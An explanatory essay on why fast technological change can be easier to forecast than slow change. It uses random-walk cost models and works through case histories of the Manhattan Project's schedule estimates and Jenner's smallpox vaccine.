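# Why fast technological change can be foreseeable and slow change can surprise

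## Speed, predictability and smoothness are three different things

Technological forecasting means estimating in advance what machines, materials and methods will be able to do, what they will cost, and when. Governments and firms use these estimates to decide what to fund and what to prepare for, and much of the current interest concerns artificial intelligence. The historical record gives little support to the common assumption that fast-moving technologies must be hard to foresee and slow-moving ones easy. The atomic bomb, smallpox vaccination, GPS, protein structure prediction, mRNA vaccines, solar power and recent AI combine speed and foreseeability in different ways, and comparing them requires some definitions.

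The rate of progress is how much a technology improves per unit of time on a given measure, for example the yearly fall in the cost of a watt. Predictability is how close forecasts come to what later happens. It can be measured only for a particular forecaster and lead time, which is the interval between the forecast and the event. Smoothness, or continuity, is whether progress keeps to its earlier trend. A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

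Two bank accounts can grow at the same speed but differ in smoothness and predictability. An office worker's balance jumps on the last Friday of each month, and the worker could give the dates and amounts a year ahead. A waiter who lives on tips adds a little every evening but can only guess what the account will hold by Christmas. Even if both save the same sum over the year, the account that grows in jumps is the more predictable one, though a stranger who knew nothing of paydays would find it baffling.

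Engineering data show a similar pattern. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the top one per cent of products and counted a year as an advance if that level rose by more than about 26 per cent. Of 63 unbroken runs of advance years, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that opened with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79.3 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. That average somewhat overstates the case for jumps, because only windows with a large first-year rise were included. The finding that most runs are short is more robust, since the share of one-year runs stayed between 72 and 83 per cent when they set the threshold for an advance anywhere from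 12 per cent to a doubling. A component that doubled in performance over a decade may well have made most of that gain in one year, but its ten-year average rate would be the same as if it had improved steadily.

### Whether, when, and what follows

A forecast can be about whether something will happen, when it will happen, or what will follow. People are often right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so saying that someone "predicted" a technology means little unless we also say what they got right.

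*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored whether a predicted event happened separately from when it happened. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins's team collected forecasts with lead times of ten years or more from 16 documents, most published between the 1960s and 1990, and could check 435 of them against events. One score recorded only whether the event had happened. On that score, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 passes, but one that they would be commonplace by then fails. Another score recorded the error in years. A forecast counted as a success only if the event came within 30 per cent of the lead time on either side of the stated date, so for a 1990 forecast about 2000, the event had to come between 1997 and 2003.

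By that standard, 37 per cent of the technology forecasts succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and forecasts from expert opinion 16 per cent. This suggests that extending trends works better, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, which may not be typical. Overall, the forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late.

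Forecasts of what a new technology will lead to are the hardest to score, and the evidence on them consists mostly of stories. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, collects some of the best. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first declined to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never mattered to communications. Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, and did not think of broadcasting. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, The New York Times put the news in a weekly radio column and suggested using the device in hearing aids. Nobody in these cases doubted that the device worked. Rosenberg argues that whether a technology will work is only one uncertainty among several, and that settling it opens others.

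Rosenberg's explanation is that inventions arrive in a primitive state, and their uses depend on later improvements to them and to other things around them. The laser was of no particular use to telephone companies until they had optical fibre. Thomas Watson senior, the head of IBM, saw little market for computers in 1949. Rosenberg thinks this was roughly right for the machines of the day, which filled a room and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes, but Watson misjudged how computers would develop. Rosenberg calls the evidence anecdotal and selected the cases for their importance, so we can't use them to estimate how often people correctly foresee the uses of a new technology. But the cases do show that people could foresee a device without foreseeing its uses.

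### The forecaster and the lead time

Whether an event is predictable depends on the forecaster as well as the event. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement, starts from the observation that one agent may be able to predict what another, with different capabilities, cannot. The same is true of people and institutions. In technology, the difference usually lies in access to information. Insiders have a project's private results, test data and schedule, while outsiders have only public information, so an event that insiders expect can surprise everyone else.

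M'Hamdi and Jeong used information available to outsiders to forecast the years in which each of 204 capabilities would advance. One statistical model used four facts about the capability's own past. A larger one added twenty facts about the products on sale, such as how many makers competed and how the typical product was changing. The added facts made the ranking of likely years worse in 15 of 19 test years. They also made the model overconfident. When it put the chance of an advance between 20 and 30 per cent, advances came 10.7 per cent of the time. A chip maker already testing next year's product faces a much easier problem, since catalogues list a component only once it is for sale.

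Lead time matters too. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Mullins, looking only at long forecasts, found similar success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at eleven to twenty, and 36 per cent beyond that. But Mullins allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counted as a success if it was off by no more than three years, and a thirty-year forecast if it was off by no more than nine. Similar success rates under that rule mean that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to lead time.

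### A random walk with drift

To say how fast errors grow, and how this depends on the rate of progress, takes a model. The most useful one is also very simple. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which researchers have since extended to any technology whose cost falls exponentially. They wrote it as a random walk in the logarithm of cost:

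y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The noise n(t) is drawn independently each year from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, called the volatility. Logarithms are convenient because equal changes in them are equal percentage changes in cost. A drift of −0.05 is a fall of about 5 per cent a year, and a drift of −0.5 is a fall of about 39 per cent.

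The older way to fit Moore's law was to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat every departure from it as temporary. A bad year then leaves no trace. In a random walk a bad year moves the starting point for all the years after it, so errors accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. A forecaster who has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes makes a second error, which grows faster. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error in the logarithm of cost is σ² multiplied by

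A = τ + τ²/m

The τ is the noise of the years still to come. The τ²/m is the cost of having estimated the drift from a limited record: a small mistake in the slope, carried forward τ years, becomes τ times as large, and squaring it gives τ². The two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. With a volatility of 0.10 and twenty years of data, the typical error is about 28 per cent five years out and a factor of 1.9 twenty years out. (A further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) enters because the forecaster must estimate σ as well, and it matters only for short records.)

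Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on historical data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. These ranged from milk and polystyrene to transistors and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they started from a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. Errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m implies, and after rescaling by volatility, the errors for very different technologies had nearly the same distribution.

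The simple model did less well on the size of the errors, predicting average squared errors about half as large as those observed. To close the gap, they let each year's shock carry over partly into the next and chose the strength of the carry-over, 0.63, to match the errors. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The agreement in size is therefore partly built in, but the agreement in shape across twenty forecast horizons is real evidence for the model. The sample also involves some hindsight, because they decided whether each technology counted as improving from its full record, which a forecaster in 1965 would not have had. Even so, beyond about eleven years progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

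One finding bears directly on speed. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose with the rate of improvement. Writing ν for that rate (the drift with its sign reversed), their straight-line fit is

σ ≈ 0.02 + 0.76ν

with an R² of 0.87, which means that the line accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. The upper end of the line rests on few points. Forty-eight of the 53 technologies improved by 0.12 a year or less, and only five by more than 0.3: laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. Those five differ a good deal among themselves. Transistors improved at 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, DNA sequencing at 0.84 with a volatility of 0.83.

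Because fast technologies are also the more volatile ones, a forecast of their cost ten years from now will miss by a wider margin than the same forecast for a slow technology. This seems to support the common assumption that fast change is harder to predict. But most people who worry about a new technology want to know when something will happen, not what the technology will cost in a given year.

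### From costs to arrival dates

A technology's arrival date is the date it first reaches a stated level of performance or use. Often that level is a threshold, and the technology is of little use below it and very useful above it. Suppose the natural logarithm of the technology's performance must still rise by a to reach the threshold; for a tenfold improvement, a = 2.3. If that logarithm rises at an average rate ν with volatility σ, how long will the wait be, and how uncertain is it?

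Statisticians solved this problem long ago. Pärna (2011), in *Inverse Gaussian Distribution*, gives the result for Brownian motion, the continuous version of the random walk: the time at which a path with drift ν first reaches the level a follows a distribution, the inverse Gaussian, with mean a/ν and a shape parameter a²/σ². The variance of that distribution is its mean cubed divided by the shape parameter, a standard property which appears in, among other places, a cosmology paper, *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017). Substituting gives

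mean wait = a/ν

variance of the wait = aσ²/ν³

After a wait of τ years, the accumulated noise in the logarithm of cost is about σ√τ. A technology that improves by ν a year needs σ√τ/ν years to make up a shortfall of that size. Squaring this and substituting a/ν for τ gives the formula for the variance. A high rate of progress brings more noise, but each unit of noise shifts the date by less.

The results below, for a tenfold improvement, come from putting Farmer and Lafond's fitted volatilities into Pärna's formula. This step is new, because Farmer and Lafond did not calculate arrival dates this way and Pärna was not writing about technology.

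| Improvement rate ν (per year) | Fitted volatility σ | Mean wait | Standard deviation of the wait | Standard deviation as a share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 46 years | 8 years | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 23 years | 4.6 years | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.6 years | 1.7 years | 37% |

A technology improving at 0.5 a year is less predictable than one improving at 0.05 if the error in the forecast date is measured as a percentage of the wait, but more predictable if it is measured in years. The forecast will miss by under two years for the fast technology and by about eight for the slow one.

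These figures depend partly on how volatility is estimated and whether shocks persist. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve instead of a straight line. Using the volatilities from that curve gives the fast technology's wait a standard deviation of 1.3 years (29 per cent of the wait), while the slow technology's stays at 8 years. The transistor's own volatility lowers the standard deviation at a rate of 0.5 to about one year. DNA sequencing, the most volatile series, has a wait of 2.7 years with a standard deviation of 1.6. Letting shocks carry over from year to year, at the strength that matched the observed errors, multiplies every standard deviation by about 1.4, to roughly 11 years for the slow technology and 2.4 for the fast one.

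Uncertainty about the drift adds more error, mostly for the slow technology. A forecaster who must estimate the rate from twenty years of data should expect an error of about 14 years on the 46-year wait (30%) and 1.9 years on the 4.6-year wait (41%). The fast technology still has the larger percentage error, but the gap in percentages has narrowed and the gap in years has grown.

The distribution also has a longer tail on the late side. For the fast technology, the most likely arrival time is about 3.7 years out, earlier than the mean of 4.6 years because a few long delays pull the mean up. A forecaster who quotes only the mean will therefore see the technology arrive early more often than late.

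These results may help explain a pattern in older forecasts. Albright (2002) found that about 80 per cent of a set of long-range forecasts in computing and communications had proved correct, against less than about 50 per cent in every other field. He credited the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. Computing was the fastest-moving field of the period and also the one forecast most accurately, which is consistent with the random-walk model. A technology that improves tenfold every five years or so will pass almost any sensible threshold within three decades despite the noise, while one that needs 46 years for the same gain may or may not reach its threshold in that time.

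A technology whose arrival is easy to date may still give little warning. A government that needs ten years to train staff or write regulations can prepare for the slow technology despite an eight-year error in the forecast, but it cannot prepare for the fast one even with a perfect forecast, because that technology arrives in under five years. The calculation also leaves out what happens after arrival. For AI, this includes takeoff speed, which is how fast abilities or effects grow once systems near or pass human level.

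### Where the assumptions can fail

The calculation assumes that the drift stays constant, that the forecaster knows the threshold, and that somebody has measured a trend, but real technologies violate each of these assumptions.

Constant drift has a good record as a rule of thumb. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still rank two trend methods, Moore's law and Wright's law, as the best that researchers have found for forecasting average costs, after tests on about 60 technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on 51 products. They found that the methods performed about equally well because production of most products grows exponentially, which makes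 a trend in production equivalent to a trend in time.

That equivalence holds only while the growth continues. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current rates of deployment solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment must slow before then, and costs will probably fall more slowly as a result. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 per cent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have shown no average decline in almost three decades. If both patterns continue, the total cost of wind power will approach a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. A random walk with constant downward drift would eventually take the cost below any level, but in Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast it never reaches 30 dollars.

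The drift can also fail because of jumps. Farmer and Lafond looked for shocks larger than a bell curve allows and found little sign of them in their forecast errors, while M'Hamdi and Jeong found that component performance advances mostly in bursts. The two results are compatible because a yearly average cost for a whole class of goods smooths out the steps of individual products, which remain visible when tracking the best one per cent of products on a single specification. The random walk is therefore more reliable for forecasting the average than for forecasting the first system to do a particular thing.

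The threshold is often less certain than the trend. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against little more than one pound for existing engines. Within a year, by Rosenberg's account, the British were running a turbine that weighed four-tenths of a pound per horsepower. The committee had considered the right measure, but its estimate was more than 30 times too high. If a forecaster is unsure by even a factor of two how much improvement is needed, the arrival date moves by 14 years at a rate of 0.05 and by 1.4 years at a rate of 0.5. For the slow technology, that shift is larger than the effect of all the yearly noise combined.

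Finally, the method needs a series of measurements in units whose meaning stays the same over time. Farmer and Lafond used the data they could find and warn that some of it is poor. For example, a 1970 television is not the same good as a 1950 one, so its price alone understates the progress. If nobody has kept records, or the technology does not yet exist in any form, there are no past yearly changes from which to estimate a drift. In the error formula, m is then zero and τ²/m has no finite value.

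## The atomic bomb, a sudden jump that insiders had scheduled

Nobody in 1940 could forecast the atomic bomb by extending a trend, because no such bomb had ever existed. The closest trend was the strength of ordinary explosives, which chemists had improved very slowly. The usual measure is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that does the same work as one unit weight of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey of abrupt advances, reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this measure in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken more than 5,000 years.

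In November 1941 a committee of American scientists estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs within three or four years. The first one exploded three years and eight months later.

### Why physicists could calculate it

In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard patented a nuclear chain reaction, though nobody then knew of a material in which it would happen. In such a reaction, a neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus, or core, of an atom) makes another nucleus give off more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, and Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process now known as fission. Frisch confirmed this by experiment on 13 January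 1939, and physicists in several countries soon told their governments that a weapon might be possible.

For a year the weapon looked impractical. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form (or isotope) that splits easily. Several physicists tried to get round this by slowing the neutrons with water, but a reaction that depends on slow neutrons makes a poor bomb. Each neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus, and by then the uranium has heated up, burst its container and spread out, which stops the reaction.

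Frisch, who had moved to Britain, solved the problem with a colleague, Rudolf Peierls. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they pointed out that nearly pure uranium-235 would need no water, because fast neutrons would split it. The number of neutrons would multiply by 2.7 every four billionths of a second, so a good part of the uranium would split before the lump could fly apart.

They could also say how big the lump had to be. Each fission releases about 2.3 neutrons, but in a small lump most of them escape through the surface before hitting another nucleus. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it four times the surface and eight times the volume, so a bigger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical radius, gains and losses balance, and the weight of the sphere is called the critical mass. A smaller sphere is harmless, while a larger one explodes as soon as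 a stray neutron sets it off.

To find it, they needed the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

λ = 1/(Nσ)

Here N is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the size of the target each nucleus presents. They assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gave a distance of 2.6 centimetres. In their theory, the critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius is as big as a golf ball and would weigh about 600 grams.

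Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. Nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure its cross-section for fast neutrons, so they had estimated it from theory. Errors in the cross-section have a large effect because the critical mass varies as 1/(ρ²σ³), where ρ is the density and σ is the cross-section. By late 1941 the more likely American figure for the cross-section was about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ cm². Putting that into their formula, with a better value for the density, gives about 14 kilograms, and American physicists were working with about 15 by the end of 1942. The match is partly luck, since the formula ignores surrounding material that would scatter escaping neutrons back into the uranium. But it supports the conclusion of *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), in which a retired physicist reworked the calculation and judged the number badly wrong but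 the analysis fundamentally sound.

Frisch and Peierls told the British government that the critical size was the only uncertainty, and that separating a small amount of uranium would settle it. They were right to worry about the size but wrong to call it the only uncertainty, because they had given little attention to the factory needed to separate the uranium.

### Why the factories set the date

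The two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so no reaction will separate them. They can be separated only by their weights, which differ by a little over one per cent. Any process that uses this difference enriches the uranium slightly at each step, so a plant has to repeat the step thousands of times. Frisch and Peierls proposed circulating a uranium gas between a hot surface and a cold one, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb in ten days. They thought separation would take several months at best, and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". By the end of 1942, American planners had settled on 25 kilograms a bomb, and at that weight the same plant would need about eight months for each one.

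Plutonium was a second material that could make a bomb. It forms in a nuclear reactor, which engineers of the time called a pile, when uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons from uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. But making it still takes an industrial reactor, months of irradiation and a chemical plant that works with intensely radioactive material.

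Nobody could test a small bomb first, because nothing explodes below the critical mass. A government therefore had to pay for most of a production plant before it could learn whether the weapon worked. The bomb would arrive at about the time the plants delivered their first few kilograms of fissile material. Predicting that date was an engineering problem of how many stages or cells to build, how long building them would take, and how much each would produce. Engineers had experience with such problems, though not with plants like these.

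### The estimates, 1941 to 1943

A committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences had just misjudged the gas turbine when the Academy asked the physicist Arthur Compton and several colleagues to review the uranium work. In May 1941 they concluded that bombs were unlikely before 1945. They also considered reactors for ships and scattering radioactive material from aircraft. They assumed that development would be fast but normal, and thought delays more likely than lucky shortcuts.

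The British were more hopeful. In July the MAUD Committee (1941), which the government had set up to look into a uranium bomb, proposed a bomb containing 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235, with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million. The committee took its date from Imperial Chemical Industries, a chemical company, which estimated that a plant could make enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944, barring some major surprise.

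Compton's committee reported again in November, this time on the bomb itself (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It said only that the critical mass lay between 2 and 100 kilograms, but argued that the wide range did not matter much, since a bigger bomb would also do more damage. It estimated very roughly that the work would take three or four years "if all possible effort is spent on the program", and that the separation plant would cost 50 to 100 million dollars and everything else about 30 million.

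The estimates then became less accurate. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that a bomb seemed to need less material than he had thought, but that the schedule was unchanged. By late May the heads of the research groups were predicting six bombs by July 1944 and possibly by that January, according to the Nuclear Museum's account of their meetings with Bush's deputy, James Conant. In June Bush and Conant told Roosevelt that a bomb would be ready early in 1944, a less accurate forecast than the academy committee had made seven months earlier with less information.

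By December 1942 the project had its first working reactor and a new manager, General Leslie Groves of the army's engineers. The Military Policy Committee (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, raised the bomb's planned size from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25. The committee estimated an "extremely small" chance of reaching a rate of one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance before or during the first half of 1945. Six months later Bush told Roosevelt to expect a bomb in early January 1945, but warned that it could come earlier or later.

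### The plutonium problem

The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of fissile material into another down a gun barrel, so that together they exceed the critical mass. But a stray neutron can start the reaction while the pieces are still closing, and the bomb then blows itself apart with a small fraction of its full force. Physicists called this a fizzle.

Some stray neutrons come from the material itself, because heavy nuclei occasionally split with no outside cause. Compton's committee had examined this process, called spontaneous fission, in 1941. Ordinary uranium showed about five spontaneous fissions per kilogram per second. If all of them came from the rare uranium-235, a 7-kilogram bomb would have to come together in about two ten-thousandths of a second. If both isotopes split at the same rate, the time available would be 140 times longer. The committee listed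 measuring spontaneous fission among the project's immediate needs.

Uranium turned out to be manageable, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, worked on a similar gun for plutonium, known as Thin Man. But in a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this. In the summer of 1944, measurements on plutonium from an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, confirmed it, and on 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. The only other way to use the material was implosion, which the US Department of Energy's historians judge to have looked like a long shot at the time.

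Implosion starts with a sphere of plutonium that is too small to explode and surrounds it with ordinary explosive, which squeezes it from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so squeezing the metal to twice its density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, leaving the sphere well above it. This happens much faster than a shell can travel down a barrel. But the squeeze has to be even, and Seth Neddermeyer, who had been testing the method with little support, could not achieve that. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested squeezing the metal much faster. After July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised most of Los Alamos around the problem.

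On 7 August 1944, Groves gave the army's chief of staff a new timetable. A uranium gun bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, and one or two more by the end of that year. Small implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The experiments did not go well enough, and in April 1945 Groves moved the first implosion test to early July (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). The date for the gun bomb did not change.

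The test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The air force dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### How close the estimates came

The table compares each dated estimate with these events. "Late" means the time from the forecast date to the first bomb's explosion on 16 July 1945, unless the entry gives another event.

| Estimate made | By whom | Forecast | Outcome |
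|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Hardly before 1945 | Correct |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for first bomb by end of 1943 | 18 months late |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Three or four years, with all possible effort | Correct (3 years 8 months) |
| May 1942 | Research heads, meeting Conant | Six bombs by July 1944, possibly by January | First bomb at least 12 months late |
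| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Early 1944 | About 17 months late |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Good chance of production by mid-1945 | Two weeks late |
| June 1943 | Bush | Early January 1945 | 6 months late |
| August 1944 | Groves | Uranium bomb by 1 August 1945; implosion bombs April to June | Uranium bomb used 6 August; implosion test 16 days late |
| April 1945 | Groves | Uranium bomb about 1 August; implosion test early July | Uranium bomb used 6 August; test 16 July |

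The December 1942 entry is the most favorable to the forecasters. The committee's summary gave the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945 as the best estimate, and the bomb came about six months later than that.

Every estimate that missed was too early. Mullins found that errors in both directions were about equally common in long-range forecasts, but a schedule is a different sort of forecast. It adds up the known tasks, and an unforeseen task can only lengthen it. The MAUD Committee assumed there would be no such tasks. By Mullins's 30 per cent standard, the British estimate and the two from mid-1942 fail badly, Bush's June 1943 estimate fails narrowly, and the December 1942 best estimate just passes.

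The November 1941 estimate is the impressive one because it gave a window only a year wide, three to four years ahead. Its accuracy may be partly luck, and it was not presented as precise. Still, two committee reports in a row pointed to 1945 before the country had spent much money on the bomb. The people who later moved the date up to 1944 did so because of encouraging research results, before they knew how large the plants would have to be.

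Insiders did much worse on cost. The December 1942 estimate for the whole programme was about 400 million dollars, and the committee warned that nobody could estimate the amount even approximately. By the end of March 1945 the project had spent 1,493 million dollars, and Groves expected the total to reach 1,950 million by the end of June, nearly five times the 1942 estimate.

They also predicted the force of the explosion poorly. In the autumn of 1944 the theorists expected the first implosion bomb to release the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of TNT, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By April they expected about 5,000. The test released between 21,000 and 24,000 tons, according to the army's calculations in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. Three months before the test, Groves had predicted its date to within about two weeks, but his estimate of its size was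 too low by a factor of four or five.

### How the project survived its own surprise

The loss of the plutonium gun could have put the project behind schedule. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, were built to make plutonium, which was unusable in a bomb without implosion. But in December 1942 the managers had decided to build three large plants at once, two to separate uranium-235 by different methods and one to make plutonium. Groves later explained that they had expected at least one to run into insurmountable difficulties. None did, and none proved so much better that they could safely abandon the others.

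Pursuing several methods at once reduced the chance that all of them would fail. If each of three independent methods has an even chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. These methods were not fully independent, since they competed for the same engineers and both uranium plants served the same bomb. But the approach did protect against the failure that occurred, because the uranium gun bomb did not depend on plutonium or implosion. In August 1944 Groves could therefore still promise one within a year. Tests with gun prototypes late that year removed most of the remaining doubt about the bomb.

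The managers also hedged in smaller ways. They built plants to make heavy water, which could replace the graphite in the reactors if graphite failed. When the uranium plants ran into trouble in 1944, the managers added a small plant that separated isotopes using the temperature difference between a hot surface and a cold one, a method Frisch and Peierls had recommended four years earlier. It made slightly enriched uranium, which they fed into one of the larger plants.

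All this cost a great deal, and the overspending is part of the reason the dates held. When the bomb grew or a method disappointed, the project bought more plant, whereas a programme with a fixed budget would have fallen behind schedule. The Military Policy Committee warned in December 1942 that without the highest priority for materials and staff, it was "absolutely impossible to predict" when production would begin. The schedule assumed that the government would pay, and it did. People who can spend money to make their own forecast come true have an advantage over outsiders in predicting the date.

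Even so, the date slipped. Frisch and Peierls had urged the work so that there would be an answer to a German bomb, but by August 1944 Groves and General George Marshall, the chief of staff, thought that Germany would probably surrender before any weapon was ready, and that Japan would be the target.

### The view from outside

An outsider in 1940 could have known that a bomb was probably possible. Frisch and Peierls noted that all the theoretical data were in print, and the MAUD Committee thought its line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". But an outsider could not have known when a bomb would be built, because that depended on how much a government had decided to spend, and the American government hid its spending. The voluntary censorship code for the press banned words such as "plutonium" and "fission". Groves listed only seven members of Congress who knew the project's general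 purpose. Roosevelt told Vice President Henry Wallace about the project but never told Wallace's successor, Harry Truman, who had to decide about the bomb within weeks of becoming president.

Americans were outsiders to the German programme, and they misjudged it for years. The December 1942 report said that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, because German work had started in 1939 and the Germans were taking heavy water from a captured plant in Norway. The committee admitted that it had almost no reliable information. From 1941 onwards, reports kept arriving from neutral countries that Germany was about to use an atomic bomb. The Germans had in fact made little progress towards one, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) dates the end of Allied fears to an intelligence mission in 1944. The committee knew enough physics to conclude that Germany could build a bomb,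 but it did not know whether Germany was trying hard.

The Soviet government relied on spying as well as physics. Groves told the secretary of war that since early 1943 it had used diplomats and spies in the United States to get details of the project. Stealing a project's schedule can let outsiders anticipate the result as insiders do.

### How long other countries took

The United States set off a bomb less than six years after Roosevelt appointed his first uranium committee, and three years after he approved full-scale production. Other countries have mostly been slower. By a rough tally, 34 countries have sought nuclear weapons and nine have got them. Excluding six countries whose histories are unclear, successful programmes took 14 years on average and failed ones lasted 20.

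These averages reflect both how hard the bomb was to make and how much each government wanted it. In 1957 the Swiss army set up a secret commission to study nuclear weapons, and more committees and reports followed, but Switzerland never built a bomb. Yugoslavia's scientists complained that officials hid from them how the research was organised. Other governments concluded that a bomb was not in their interest, and South Africa gave up the ones it had. Many countries that started later took longer than the Americans, even though they knew that the weapon worked and could sometimes buy uranium or a reactor design from abroad.

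The standard deviation among the countries that succeeded is 13 years, almost as large as the mean of 14, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from one year to 27. A forecaster who knew that a country had started a programme, but knew nothing of its budget or plants, would have only that range to go on.

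## Smallpox vaccination, an unforeseen discovery and a planned eradication

In 1796 Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, showed that a mild disease of cattle protected a boy against smallpox. He had no theory from which anyone could have predicted a vaccine, whereas the physicists who proposed the atomic bomb could calculate that it would work before anyone built one. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, within a year of the date that officials had set a decade earlier for ending the disease.

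### A discovery without a theory

Doctors in the eighteenth century already had one way to prevent smallpox, which then caused about one death in ten, according to *Edward Jenner*, a review of Jenner's career. People had long noticed that survivors never caught the disease twice and, as *Early Efforts at Control* explains, that infection through a scratch usually made a person much less ill. Variolation relied on both facts. An inoculator put matter from a ripe pustule under the skin of a healthy person, who then had a real but usually mild case of smallpox. The practice was old in Africa, India and China, and Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, learned of it in the Ottoman Empire in 1717.

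Variolation also gave doctors a test for immunity, which led Jenner to cowpox. Some of the country people he inoculated did not develop smallpox however often he tried, and they told him that they had caught cowpox from milking. Jenner wrote in *On the Origin of the Vaccine Inoculation* (1801) that dairy workers had a vague idea that cowpox prevented smallpox, but older farmers said nobody had believed this in their youth. He thought this was because inoculators had seldom treated poor people until the Suttons, a family in the trade, made the practice common, so few milkers had tested their immunity. Some milkers were still very sure they were immune. According to a manuscript printed in *Small-Pox* (1862), Betty Bowman, who was eighty, told another woman in 1792 that she would never have smallpox because she had caught cowpox when young.

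The belief was often wrong. Some milkers who had had cowpox caught smallpox anyway, and the doctors Jenner asked all told him not to rely on it. Dairies called several different eruptions on cows' teats cowpox, and Jenner concluded that only one of them gave protection. He also concluded that matter from that one lost its power as the sore aged, so one person might milk a cow and become immune, while another who milked her a day later might get a sore but no protection.

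On 14 May 1796 Jenner took cowpox matter from the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. Six weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. The Royal Society turned down Jenner's paper. According to *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, he then had to wait two years for cowpox to break out again before he could repeat the trial. He published the results privately in 1798.

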